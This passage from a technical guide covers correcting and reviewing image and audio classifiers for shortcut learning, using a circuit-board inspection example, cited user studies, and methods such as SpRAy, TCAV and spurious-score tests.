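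Empty masks changed the score by less than 2.5 points for five of the six methods. The exception was the penalty on contextual decomposition, which gained 3.5 points on digits and 6.0 on clothing, though its results varied widely between runs. A missing correction therefore usually does no harm beyond losing the improvement it would have brought. With arbitrary masks on clothing, counterexamples lost 1.2 points and the penalty on plain gradients gained 1.4, but the penalty on influence functions lost 37.3, probably because training collapsed in some runs.

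An arbitrary mask is a fairly harmless mistake. Marking the solder joint as irrelevant is worse, and an inspector might do it by accident or someone might do it deliberately to damage the model. Friedrich and colleagues tested neither the accidental nor the deliberate case.

The linear model with two cues gives a rough idea of how wrong masks would affect training. Suppose a share *q* of the masks wrongly mark the crack and the rest mark the tag. The average penalty is then 0.1 × [(1 − *q*) × *w*₂² + *q* × *w*₁²]. The total loss is 1.10 − 0.8*q* for the model that follows the tag and 0.32 + 0.8*q* for the model that follows the crack. Training selects the model that follows the crack as long as fewer than about 49% of the masks are wrong.

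A few careless masks would therefore do little harm in this example, but one person who supplied half of the 40 masks could reverse the result. Engineers should limit the share of corrections from any one person and record who made each one, so that they can remove that person's corrections later. A neural network can learn many more models than the two in this example, so wrong masks might also make it less sensitive to joints without making it use tags.

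### How well people correct explanations

People may also correct explanations differently depending on when they see the model fail, which psychologists call an order effect. In an earlier experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people who first saw a system succeed relied on it too much and made more mistakes, while those who saw early errors underestimated it. But participants chose what to inspect and couldn't correct the system, so the experiment was quite unlike an XIL session.

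Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, ran two larger experiments that resemble one more closely. They showed people blurred photographs of faces, each with a box that supposedly marked the region a model had used. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. The model was fictitious, which let the researchers decide when it would fail.

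In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 photographs in a single session. The box was right in 60% of them, and the errors came mostly early, evenly throughout or mostly late, depending on the participant. In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 photographs and believed that the researchers had updated the model in between. The box was right in 40%, 60% or 80% of the photographs in the first session, and in 60% for everyone in the second session.

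| Measure | Model improves | Model stays the same | Model gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session: share of the face inside the participant's box | 76% | 75% | 76% |
| One session: overlap with the model's box when it was wrong and the photograph difficult | 19% | 24% | 24% |
| One session: rating of the model, out of 7 | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |
| Second of two sessions: share of the face inside the participant's box | 78% | 78% | 78% |
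| Second of two sessions: overlap with the model's box, all photographs | 63% | 62% | 61% |
| Second of two sessions: rating of the model, out of 7 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

The only clear order effect is in the second row. People who saw many errors early followed wrong boxes slightly less on difficult photographs, which is not a disadvantage when looking for faults. The difficulty of the photograph mattered far more. In the single session, participants' boxes covered 88% of the face in easy photographs and 62% in difficult ones. They also did worse when correcting a wrong box (69%) than when the box was already right (80%). A company would therefore gain more from sharper images, a zoom function and enough time than from a carefully planned order.

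Shuffling is still worthwhile because it takes no extra effort. A program that selects the most uncertain examples first will tend to put the model's errors at the start, so engineers should collect a batch and shuffle it before the session. Order effects between sessions would be harder to avoid, because each session would need new experts. Pesenti and colleagues found no sign that new experts are necessary, and suggest that people may reset their expectations when they learn that the model has changed. Engineers should therefore tell experts about every update.

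The participants were members of the public who judged faces for a few minutes, though. A vibration analyst who has watched a model fail for months may not set that experience aside so easily. The experiments could also have missed very small effects, because the researchers chose sample sizes to detect small-to-medium ones.

Agreeing with the model's output may cause a more serious bias. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) describes an experiment in which only about a dozen people rated explanations while labelling examples. The ratings differed between correct and incorrect predictions, but people seemed less inclined to accept a prediction and fault its explanation than to reject a prediction and accept its explanation. If the tendency is real, it makes shortcuts harder to find, because the model gets the right output for the wrong reason on most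 tagged boards. An interface could counter this by showing the heatmap and asking about it before revealing the prediction.

### Seeing the data as well as the model

An expert may also fail to correct a model because the display doesn't show what is wrong with its training data. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked healthcare workers to improve a model that predicts diabetes. The data covered 768 women and included an abnormal number of zeros. The participants chose which measurements and patients the model should learn from, rather than marking explanations. They did this by hand or by accepting automatic corrections, then retrained the model and saw its new accuracy.

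Seventy people each had 15 minutes with one of three dashboards. One described the data, including the spread of each measurement and any quality problems. Another showed the model's most important inputs and main decision rules. The third combined the two, and 16 of the 18 people who used it improved the model. Their final models were significantly more accurate than those of either other group, but they also reported a heavier workload. Trust and understanding didn't differ significantly between the groups.

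Bhattacharya and colleagues also conclude that describing the data helps more than describing the model, because 59.25% of the group given data descriptions improved the model, compared with 40% of the group given model descriptions. But these groups had 25 and 27 members respectively, and 59.25% of 25 is 14.8 people. The percentages match whole numbers of people only if they are reversed, as 10 of 25 and 16 of 27, so the paper has probably swapped either the rates or the group sizes. Either way, the difference in final accuracy between the two groups wasn't significant.

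The combined dashboard's lead is uncertain. The researchers excluded 22 of their 92 recruits for not finishing the tasks or the survey. If the recruits were divided evenly among the three groups, the combined group lost about 13 of 31 people and the others about 4 and 6, so the results may leave out the people who coped worst with the crowded display. Participants could also retrain repeatedly and keep their best score on the same test data, so part of each gain may be luck. Because the researchers didn't plant a shortcut, the experiment can't show which dashboard would reveal one.

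Interviews with another 30 healthcare workers help explain why the data mattered. Sixteen found explanations of the model insufficient on their own, or couldn't act on them. They already had views on which measurements matter in diabetes, and a ranking of the model's inputs didn't change these. They did learn something new from seeing the data. One participant, for example, inferred from the zeros in the data that the problem might lie in the recording system and not in the patients.

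In the factory, engineers could put a count beside the heatmap, showing how many defective and how many good boards carry a tag. An inspector who knows the repair worker's habit would understand the count immediately.

### Does correcting a model reduce trust in it?

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reviews research on human teams, which suggests that people trust a decision more when their views are considered and less when they are asked for their views and then ignored. Honeycutt and colleagues expected the same with a machine. They showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs in which a system had supposedly marked the faces with boxes. In half of the conditions, people were asked only whether each result was right. In the other half, they were also asked to correct the boxes and were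 told that the system would learn from this. In fact, the researchers had fixed all the results in advance, with 18 errors in 90 photographs.

People who made corrections trusted the system less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy, even when its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%. Making corrections had a modest effect, explaining roughly 5% of the variation in trust and 3.5% in the estimates. The researchers suggest that people remember errors better after spending time on them.

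However, the two groups differed both in what they did and in what they believed about the system. A follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), separated these factors with 107 people and a system whose accuracy stayed at 80%. Telling people that the system was learning made no significant difference. Correcting boxes made them more likely to think the system had got worse. The abstract also reports lower trust and lower estimates of accuracy, but neither difference was significant in this experiment. Two of the experiment's four groups came from the 2020 data, so it isn't an independent replication.

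The researchers then ran two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, on a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. It showed the five words that had contributed most to each decision, and some participants could replace them. Replacing words is closer to explanatory training than moving boxes is, and it had no significant effect on participants' trust in the system or their estimates of its accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues think the results differed from those for face detection because people can reasonably disagree about which words are relevant, but not about whether a face is present. They acknowledge that they didn't vary this directly, and that the text system also explained more.

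Other evidence suggests a benefit. In *Improved Explanatory Efficacy on Human Affect and Workload through Interactive Process* (2019), users who could give feedback on a recommendation system's explanations felt more positive and more in control, with little mental effort. Explanations can also affect trust without any feedback. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues warn in *No Explainability without Accountability* that explanations can undermine trust or promote over-reliance. Correcting a model therefore does not always affect trust in the same way, and the 2020 result is not a good reason for a company to avoid asking for corrections.

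In the 2026 experiments, people misjudged progress in both tasks. Their estimates of accuracy fell over the three rounds with faces and rose with text, although true accuracy stayed at 80%. An expert's impression that a model has improved is therefore poor evidence that the corrections worked. Engineers should use edited photographs to test whether they worked and show the expert the result.

### Collecting the answers

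Inspectors can give engineers feedback by marking a heatmap, changing a label, writing a comment or overruling the model. Software can log an overruling without asking the inspector for anything more. Honeycutt and colleagues suggested in 2020 that such implicit feedback might keep people from dwelling on errors, but they also cite a system for recommending research papers that improved significantly when users stated their interests in addition. A log records that an inspector disagreed but not the reason, so it can't replace a marked heatmap. Users in the EXPLAIN project also proposed reporting unclear or incorrect explanations and adding the images concerned to the training set.

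Each answer should take little effort. The 2026 review by Honeycutt and colleagues cites several studies in which more control increased the mental load and people used it less. But the easiest option isn't always the best. In EXMOS, 12 of the 30 people interviewed found automatic corrections faster but harder to understand than manual ones. In the larger group, manual corrections succeeded more often with every dashboard. With the combined dashboard, for example, 75% of manual attempts succeeded, compared with 59% of automatic ones. A single click is enough to confirm a sound explanation, but an inspector who sees a fault should be able to mark it precisely.

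People should also see what their feedback changed, as EluciDebug's users did. According to the same review, some users get more frustrated when a system seems to ignore their feedback than when it never asks for any. If retraining runs overnight, the engineers could show an inspector the next morning which boards now get a different output and how often removing a tag still changes the answer. A higher accuracy score isn't enough. One EXMOS participant saw the score rise but couldn't understand why, and three others asked for a change history and a way to return to an earlier version.

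### When experts disagree

Suppose three inspectors outline the same tag. All three outlines include 300 pixels, exactly two include another 100, and only one includes a further 200. How to combine them depends on how the engineers will correct the model. The 300 shared pixels are the safest choice for a penalty, where oversized masks do the most damage. A counterexample has to remove the whole tag, so using all 600 pixels is safest there.

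Engineers could also give each pixel in the penalty's mask a value equal to the share of inspectors who marked it. The right-reasons loss squares this value, so a pixel that one of three inspectors marked would count one-ninth as much as a pixel that all three marked.

Averaging doesn't help when experts disagree about which cue is relevant. If one inspector marks the tag as irrelevant and another marks the joint, a mask that combines their views trains the model to use neither. The inspectors need to discuss the case, or a third person needs to review it.

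Even then, a simple majority vote can be less accurate than the best expert alone. Suppose a senior inspector judges 90% of cues correctly, two newcomers each judge 70% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. A majority vote among the three is right 86.8% of the time, so the company would do better to ask only the senior inspector.

The standard remedy is to weight each vote by ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the person's accuracy. The senior inspector gets a weight of 2.20 and each newcomer 0.85, so two newcomers can't outvote the senior inspector, but three could. The newcomers' opinions are still valuable when they lose the vote, because when both disagree with the senior inspector on a yes-or-no question, the senior inspector is right only 62% of the time. Engineers should test a cue that splits the vote this way rather than accept the result.

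### Seniority and shared mistakes

Friedrich and colleagues suggest, as future work, weighting feedback by the user's knowledge and certainty. This makes sense because an experienced vibration analyst will recognise patterns that a trainee has never seen. But the weighting assumes that users' errors are unrelated. If three senior inspectors are each wrong about 10% of cues, they will all be wrong together on only 0.1% of cues if their errors are unrelated, but on 10% if they learned from the same person and make the same mistakes.

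The paper tag could easily be such a mistake. Inspectors who have relied on the repair worker's judgement for years may see nothing wrong with a model that does the same. If a newcomer from another line marks the tag as irrelevant, three senior inspectors with a vote weight of 3 each outvote the newcomer, whose vote has a weight of 1. The model keeps using the tag, and its high score on the factory's own images seems to confirm that the senior inspectors were right.

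Peer approval has the same weakness. Four of the healthcare workers interviewed for EXMOS suggested that groups should review changes to the training data, and Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend a panel of lead doctors, lead nurses or researchers. Group review would stop a careless individual from deleting important data, but a senior panel could also reject the one important objection.

Weighting by measured accuracy is better than weighting by seniority if the test can expose the shared mistake. Suppose engineers set the weights by having inspectors judge boards whose true condition is known from an electrical test. On boards from the original line, an inspector who just follows the tags scores 95% and gets a weight of 2.94, while one who examines the joints scores 93% and gets 2.59. The test boards should therefore come from several lines and include many that break the usual pattern.

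Weights are most useful for routine questions, such as whether a joint is cracked. Engineers shouldn't use them to decide whether to investigate a suspected shortcut. If even one inspector objects to the tag, engineers should test it on edited photographs, which takes less time than arguing about whose opinion should count.

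## Reviewing a trained model before release

Corrections during training only deal with faults that somebody noticed. Explanation review gives domain experts a second chance to find the others, and Faubel and colleagues expect it to ensure that only robust and reliable models go into production. That is a lot to expect from a few people looking at heatmaps, so the review needs a fixed procedure:

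1. Engineers run the statistical validation. A model that fails goes back to training without taking up any expert's time.
2. They choose the cases that the experts will see.
3. The experts inspect explanations, first one by one and then in groups.
4. If something looks wrong, they write down a suspicion that a test could refute, such as "a paper tag makes the model call a board defective".
5. Engineers alter the suspected cue and measure how much the outputs change.
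6. The company releases the model, retrains it or rejects it, and records why.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) sorts methods for detecting shortcuts into four families, three of which fit into these steps. One family looks for patterns in a model's performance, which helps engineers choose cases. Another helps people read explanations, and a third alters inputs to check how the outputs change. The fourth uses causal analysis, which needs data from deliberate interventions or a trustworthy map of causes and effects, and few plants will have either.

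### Choosing the cases

As in a training session, a random sample can miss a fault altogether. If a share *p* of all cases would reveal it, a random sample of *n* cases contains at least one of them with probability:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of cases reveal the fault, a random sample of 50 cases has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. The sample size needed for a 95% chance is about 3 divided by the proportion of cases that reveal the fault. A fault that shows in one case in a thousand therefore needs about 3,000 cases, which is too many to look at one by one.

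A reviewer may see such a case without recognising the fault. If the reviewer has a one-in-four chance of recognising it each time it appears, only 0.5% of cases will reveal it. Reviewing 150 cases then gives a 53% chance of finding the fault, and the reviewer would need about 600 cases to reach 95%.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that each case gives the reviewer an independent chance to notice the fault. A reviewer who sees nothing odd about the first tag will probably see nothing odd about the tenth. If one reviewer in four would recognise the fault at first sight and the others never would, a single reviewer with 150 cases finds it 24% of the time, and more cases can't raise that above 25%. Four reviewers looking at the same 150 cases would find it 65% of the time, as long as they don't tend to miss the same faults. Once the sample is fairly large, it makes more sense to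 add a reviewer from another production line than to add cases.

Engineers should also show the experts the model's mistakes. The tag rule gets about 10 of the factory's 200 held-out images wrong, and experts can see the fault much more easily when they view these boards side by side than when they view a random sample.

Steinmann and colleagues describe another way to find such boards, by training a deliberately simple network. If shortcuts are easier to learn than the real task, the images the simple network gets wrong are probably those where the shortcut fails. This should work for paper tags, but not for a shortcut that is as hard to learn as the defects.

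### Grouping heatmaps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small local patterns in an image. They were almost equally good at finding horses, scoring 81.6 and 80.5 out of 100.

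The heatmaps showed that the neural network used the horse and rider, while the older classifier mainly used the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. When the researchers cut out the tag, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". Researchers had used these photographs for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

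The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output back through the layers. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a unit with a relevance of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. The scores of all the pixels therefore add up to the output.

Going through heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to group them first:

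1. Compute a heatmap for every image in a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to decide how many groups there are, and show the groups to a person.

Spectral clustering treats heatmaps as points joined by links, with stronger links between more similar heatmaps. The software builds a matrix with each heatmap's total link strength on the diagonal and the negative of each individual link strength everywhere else. This matrix has one eigenvalue at or near zero for each well-separated group. Suppose two heatmaps highlight tags and two highlight solder joints, with link strengths of 1 within each pair and 0.05 between the pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.2, 2.1 and 2.1, and the jump after the second one indicates two groups.

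SpRAy found four groups among the older classifier's heatmaps for horse photographs. One group highlighted horses and riders, and another highlighted hurdles and other signs of a riding event. The other two highlighted the source tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. A reviewer could look at a few examples from each group and see all four of the classifier's strategies within minutes.

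SpRAy also found a fault that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The neural network accepted only square images, so the software padded the borders of other photographs with extra pixels. In aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. When the researchers changed the padding method, the network's outputs changed strongly. This is good evidence for looking at groups of heatmaps as well as single ones, although it is only one case and comes from the method's inventors.

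SpRAy works best when a cue always appears in the same place. It put tags in upright photographs and tags in wide ones into separate groups, probably because it compares heatmaps position by position. If a worker stuck paper tags anywhere on a board, SpRAy would scatter the tagged images over many groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to sort images by whether they contained a shortcut, with little data and very strong correlations. They report that it struggled with complex features and very small groups. It could miss a group like the 25 tagged good boards among the factory's 1,000 images.

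### Reviewing concepts

A group of heatmaps shows which parts of the inputs influenced the model's outputs, but a person still has to work out what features the model used there. Concept-based tools are designed to name those features.

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) starts from a concept the reviewer already has in mind, such as paper tags. Engineers collect pictures of paper tags and random pictures, then find the direction in one of the network's hidden layers that best separates the two sets. They then calculate, for each defective board, whether a small step in that direction would raise its "defective" score. If it would for 90 of 100 boards, the TCAV score is 0.9. They repeat this with random pictures in place of the tags to see whether a score of 0.9 is unusual.

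TCAV can't find a shortcut that nobody has thought of. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by describing every component of a network, usually every neuron. Its method, SemanticLens, first picks the images that activate a neuron most strongly and crops them to the part responsible. A second model that can compare images with text, such as CLIP, then turns each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the neuron. In tests on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, 30 crops per neuron were enough for a stable average.

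Reviewers can then search the network with words. The software measures how similar each neuron's vector is to the vector for a phrase, then subtracts the neuron's similarity to an empty phrase. Suppose a neuron scores 0.31 for "paper label", 0.22 for "solder joint" and 0.20 for the empty phrase. Subtracting leaves 0.11 for "paper label" and 0.02 for "solder joint", so the neuron probably responds to labels. Relevance scores show how much the neuron contributes to a particular output, and reviewers can use the crops to find the training images from which the network learned the cue.

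For a full audit, experts write one list of valid concepts and one of concepts the model shouldn't use. The software compares every neuron with both lists. Neurons that match neither are the most interesting, because they may respond to a shortcut the experts didn't expect. Dreyer and colleagues demonstrated such an audit on a skin cancer model with the ABCDE rule, a checklist doctors use for suspicious moles.

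SemanticLens needs someone who knows the task to write the lists and judge the unexpected neurons, although its developers describe it as working without human input. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and an average over crops of tags and capacitors may describe neither. CLIP may also fail to distinguish a sound solder joint from a cold one, which would make its descriptions useless for the question the inspectors care about most.

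Similar tools exist for sound. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, cut out the segments that best explain a classifier's decisions, have several audio-language models describe them, and use a language model to find the descriptions that recur. On data in which the researchers controlled the correlations, this revealed a classifier that used laughter to detect applause. Vibration analysts could use the same steps, but audio-language models may be unable to describe the sound of a worn bearing, so the analysts might have to listen to the segments and write the descriptions themselves.

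Some evidence suggests that people can act on concepts. Furby et al. (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, describe earlier work in which removing concepts that people chose worked better than removing random ones and almost as well as retraining. But they found no earlier study that tested concept-based models on real-world tasks.

### Testing a suspicion

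A highlighted tag may be a false alarm, like the watermarks on the cats and dogs. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) scored how closely heatmaps matched a map that marked only a planted tag, with 1 meaning identical. On photographs of dogs, gradient heatmaps scored 0.71 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that ignored it.

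*UNMASK* (2026) describes a quick first check for text classifiers, which engineers run before they spend time on edited examples. They take examples that contain the suspected cue but whose correct label contradicts it, and count how often the model still gives the label that usually goes with the cue. They then compare this rate with the rate among examples without the cue.

In the factory's 200 held-out images, about 5 of the 100 good boards carry a tag. The tag rule classifies all five as defective and none of the other 95. If tags made no difference, the chance of five mistakes falling on exactly these five boards would be about one in 75 million. *UNMASK* runs this check on the training data, but held-out images are safer because a network can memorise the few training images that contradict a shortcut.

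Counting can still mislead, because the repair worker tags boards that look bad. The five tagged good boards may have ugly joints, and the model may be reacting to those instead of the tags. Engineers settle this by changing only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) define a "spurious score" for this purpose. To calculate it for the tags, engineers add a tag to images of untagged boards that the model classifies as good, then find the share that it now classifies as defective.

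They should also paste a patch of bare board of the same size onto the same images. If the tag changes 20 answers out of 100 and the bare patch changes 15, the model is mostly reacting to the editing. They should also remove tags from defective boards to see whether the model then passes them, because passing defects is usually more dangerous than rejecting good boards.

Adebayo and colleagues called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1. These limits suited models that they had built to be clearly one or the other, but a real candidate may well fall in between. The company can convert such a score into errors on the production line. For example, if the score is 0.2 and half of the good boards have tags, the model would reject about 10% of good boards because of their tags. The company can then compare the cost of these rejections with the cost of another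 round of training.

If editing 100 boards changes none of the model's answers, the true rate of changed answers could still be about 3%, by the same calculation as for the sample size.

This kind of test also works for cues that a heatmap can't outline. The explanation methods in the 2022 study struggled to reveal a model's reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about the blur. But engineers can blur the background of sharp photographs and count how many answers change. Steinmann and colleagues describe similar tests for sound, such as adjusting a recording's tone slightly, which shouldn't change the answer. Another method removes one band of frequencies at a time and measures the loss, which would suit vibration data. All of these tests depend on someone knowing which changes shouldn't matter, which is mainly the domain expert's job.

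### Shortcuts found in practice

The best-known industrial-scale examples come from medicine. Delzer and Bender describe a model for detecting pneumonia that used markers on chest X-rays. The markers differed between hospitals, and so did pneumonia rates. They also mention models that detected cancer from the staining patterns of a particular laboratory or scanner. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) cite a hip fracture model that relied on the type of scanner.

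A model can score well by relying only on a hospital marker in the X-rays. Suppose 80% of the X-rays from hospital A and 10% of those from hospital B show pneumonia, and each hospital supplies half of the images. The rule "marker A means pneumonia" is right for 80% of hospital A's images and 90% of hospital B's, or 85% overall. But it can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones within either hospital, because it gives every patient there the same answer. Companies can check for this problem by calculating scores separately for each production line, supplier or camera before the expert review starts.

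The case closest to explanation review concerns COVID-19. According to Steinmann and colleagues, researchers showed heatmaps of lung images to radiologists, who judged whether the model was using features unrelated to the disease. These included arrows, image borders, annotations found only in that dataset and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. To help examine the radiologists' suspicions, the researchers then generated altered images showing which features went with a different diagnosis.

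As with the cooling valve, whether a finding counts as a fault depends on how the company will use the model. Lapuschkin and colleagues' older classifier recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and it classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish such real-world correlations from those that come only from how the data was collected, like the tags on the horse photographs. A model that relies on water may work for years in a harbour, but it will fail in a dry dock. The horse tags could be missing from the next batch of photographs. Experts should therefore write down the intended use before they decide whether a cue is acceptable.

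These cases show that explanations can expose real shortcuts, but not how often, because shortcuts that every reviewer missed go unreported. Researchers have to plant shortcuts themselves to measure how often reviewers find them.

### Do reviewers find planted shortcuts?

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with each model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some models were sound, and others relied on backgrounds that the researchers had planted.

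With plain gradients, the median rating was 4 for the sound model and 2 for the one with the shortcut. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, gave the same medians. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models. Most people who saw the faulty model said that the heatmap didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

Participants rejected other faulty models more firmly. A model trained with wrong labels received medians of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong. Reviewers can't rely on seeing wrong predictions before release, because the model has already passed statistical validation and a shortcut usually gives the right answer.

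The 2022 experiment asked whether it matters if reviewers know what to look for. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts and said nothing to the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training examples or only the predictions. Their median ratings, on the same scale, were as follows:

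| What participants saw | Not told: sound model | Not told: faulty model | Told: sound model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led people to reject the faulty model when they didn't know about the shortcut. Those who knew rejected it only when shown TCAV explanations. A company that released every model with a median of 3 or more would have released the faulty one in seven of the eight conditions.

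With heatmaps or TCAV scores, reviewers' median rating of the faulty model was one point below that of the sound one, whether or not they knew about the shortcut. With predictions alone, it was never lower. These two explanations therefore gave reviewers some information, though too little for a firm decision. Telling people about shortcuts lowered both TCAV ratings by a point and left the gap unchanged. The one clear rejection may therefore reflect general suspicion rather than better detection, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

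*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score that can compare all types of explanation methods when nobody knows the shortcut in advance. But a person can miss information that an explanation contains.

In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to speech recordings so that a model would use them to recognise emotions. The explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. According to the paper, this would expose the problem to a developer or user who didn't know about it. That seems plausible for a cough, but the test had no reviewers, so it didn't measure whether people would notice the problem. A model trained on the original recordings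 also gave the cough some importance.

People did better in an experiment where they could test the model on their own text. For *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), researchers inserted certain words into positive film reviews, trained a model on them and asked practitioners to identify the inserted words. The practitioners saw explanations for reviews that the model had misclassified and could also enter text to see how the model classified it. They were most successful with a method that highlights the influential words within influential training examples. When shown whole training examples without highlighting, they mostly gave up early. The most successful group also spent the most time and tried the most inputs, so part of its success may come from testing the model rather than from the explanations.

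None of these experiments tested the whole six-step procedure. In both of Adebayo and colleagues' studies, people rated models from the explanations they were given, without seeing SpRAy's groups or editing any images. They were also not domain experts reviewing a model of their own process. An inspector knows better than a member of the public what a model should look at, but may also have got used to the tags. The results are a strong reason not to release a model just because experts looked at some heatmaps and raised no objection, but they are much weaker evidence against a review that groups the explanations and tests every suspicion.

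### Measuring a company's own reviewers

A company can measure how good its reviewers are by planting faults, as the researchers did, and counting how many its own experts find.

Engineers can test reviewers with the same planted stickers they used to test explanation methods. They first use edited photographs to confirm that one model relies on the sticker and its comparison model doesn't. They then give reviewers both kinds of model, mixed with the real candidate, without telling them which is which. The stickers should vary in size and position, and some planted cues should have no clear outline, such as a colour tint or blur, so that the test measures more than how well people spot stickers.

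Suppose the reviewers flag 12 of 20 faulty models and 5 of 20 sound ones, and that one in five of the company's real candidates has a shortcut. Of 100 candidates, they would then flag 12 of the 20 faulty ones and 20 of the 80 sound ones. Only 12 of the 32 flagged models would be faulty, which is another reason to test a suspicion before acting on it. Of the 68 models that pass, 8 would be faulty. A pass is therefore useful but doesn't rule out a shortcut, since it only lowers the chance of one from 20% to about 12%.

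Testing a review with 20 faulty models can show that it is very poor, but 20 is too few to measure a decent review precisely. If reviewers find 12 of the 20, their true detection rate could be from about 36% to 81%. Training 40 extra models may also be too expensive. It would be cheaper to include a few planted models in each review and combine the results over time.

The company can also use the planted faults to improve its review. If reviewers miss a sticker in single heatmaps but notice it in grouped ones, the company should show them the groups first. If they notice it but still recommend the model, as some of the 2020 participants did, they may need clearer instructions about what should stop a release.

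### The visual inspection case

In EXPLAIN, the Dutch companies Prodrive and Mek worked on the inspection of circuit boards and finished products. Inspectors check whether parts are present, aligned and undamaged. They did many of these checks by hand or with older software, which missed defects, raised many false alarms and made defects hard to trace. A model can flag possible defects, but the inspectors still make the final decision.

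After trying the dashboard, users proposed adding images with unclear or incorrect explanations to the training set. They thought such an explanation might mean the model had misinterpreted the image, and that training on these images could make it more robust. According to the EXPLAIN project's guidebook, this would connect explanation review with repeated retraining. Some users also wanted to see the heatmaps, images and predictions together in the tool for managing the training data.

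The proposal is attractive because inspectors don't need to know machine learning to carry it out. A strange heatmap is also easier to report than a fully formed suspicion. But the guidebook presents the proposal as a suggestion and gives no measurements of whether it works.

If the model relies on a shortcut, adding the reported images to the training set could even make things worse. Suppose inspectors report 50 defective boards because the heatmap highlights the tag, and the engineers add these images with their correct label, "defective". Predicting from the tag gives the correct label for all 50, so the accuracy of that rule on the training set rises from 95.0% to 95.2%. The new images therefore reinforce the behaviour that the inspectors objected to. Engineers need to add boards on which the tag and the label disagree, or train the model on the inspectors' corrections as well as the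 labels.

An unclear heatmap can have causes other than a shortcut. The image may be blurred or unlike anything in the training data, in which case training on more images of that kind would help. The explanation method may have failed, in which case retraining would be pointless. A person should sort the reported images by likely cause before anyone adds them to the training data.

The users also liked a two-dimensional plot of the samples, which helped them find images unlike the rest. This group-level view can reveal different things depending on what the software plots. A plot based on the images puts boards that look similar together, so an inspection team could use it to find unusual boards. Lapuschkin and colleagues instead cluster heatmaps to group images by how the model reached its answer, which could help the team find answers the model reached for unusual reasons.

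### Release, retrain or reject

The company should set its limits before the review, while nobody knows which result would delay the launch. For each suspected cue, it needs to decide how many additional good boards the model may reject and how many additional defects the model may miss. The company can release the model if the test results stay within these limits, tests have not supported the remaining suspicions, and the reviewers have found a reasonable share of the recently planted faults.

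Retraining makes sense when the model relies on a wrong cue and the data contain enough information to correct it through counterexamples or a penalty in the loss function. The retrained model then goes through statistical validation and review again, with new cases.

Sometimes more training on the same data can't be relied on to fix the problem. If every defective board in the images has a tag and no good board does, engineers can edit the tags out, but they have no real untagged defective boards on which to check whether the model has learned to detect the defects themselves. The company should then reject the model and collect data from another line. It should also reject a model whose accuracy falls below the required level once the model stops using the shortcut, since the earlier score wasn't a fair estimate of its ability.

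A company might also release a model for limited use, for example only on a line where workers no longer tag boards before the camera. This is reasonable if someone checks that the condition still holds, but people easily forget such conditions, so the limit should appear on the operators' display as well as in a report.

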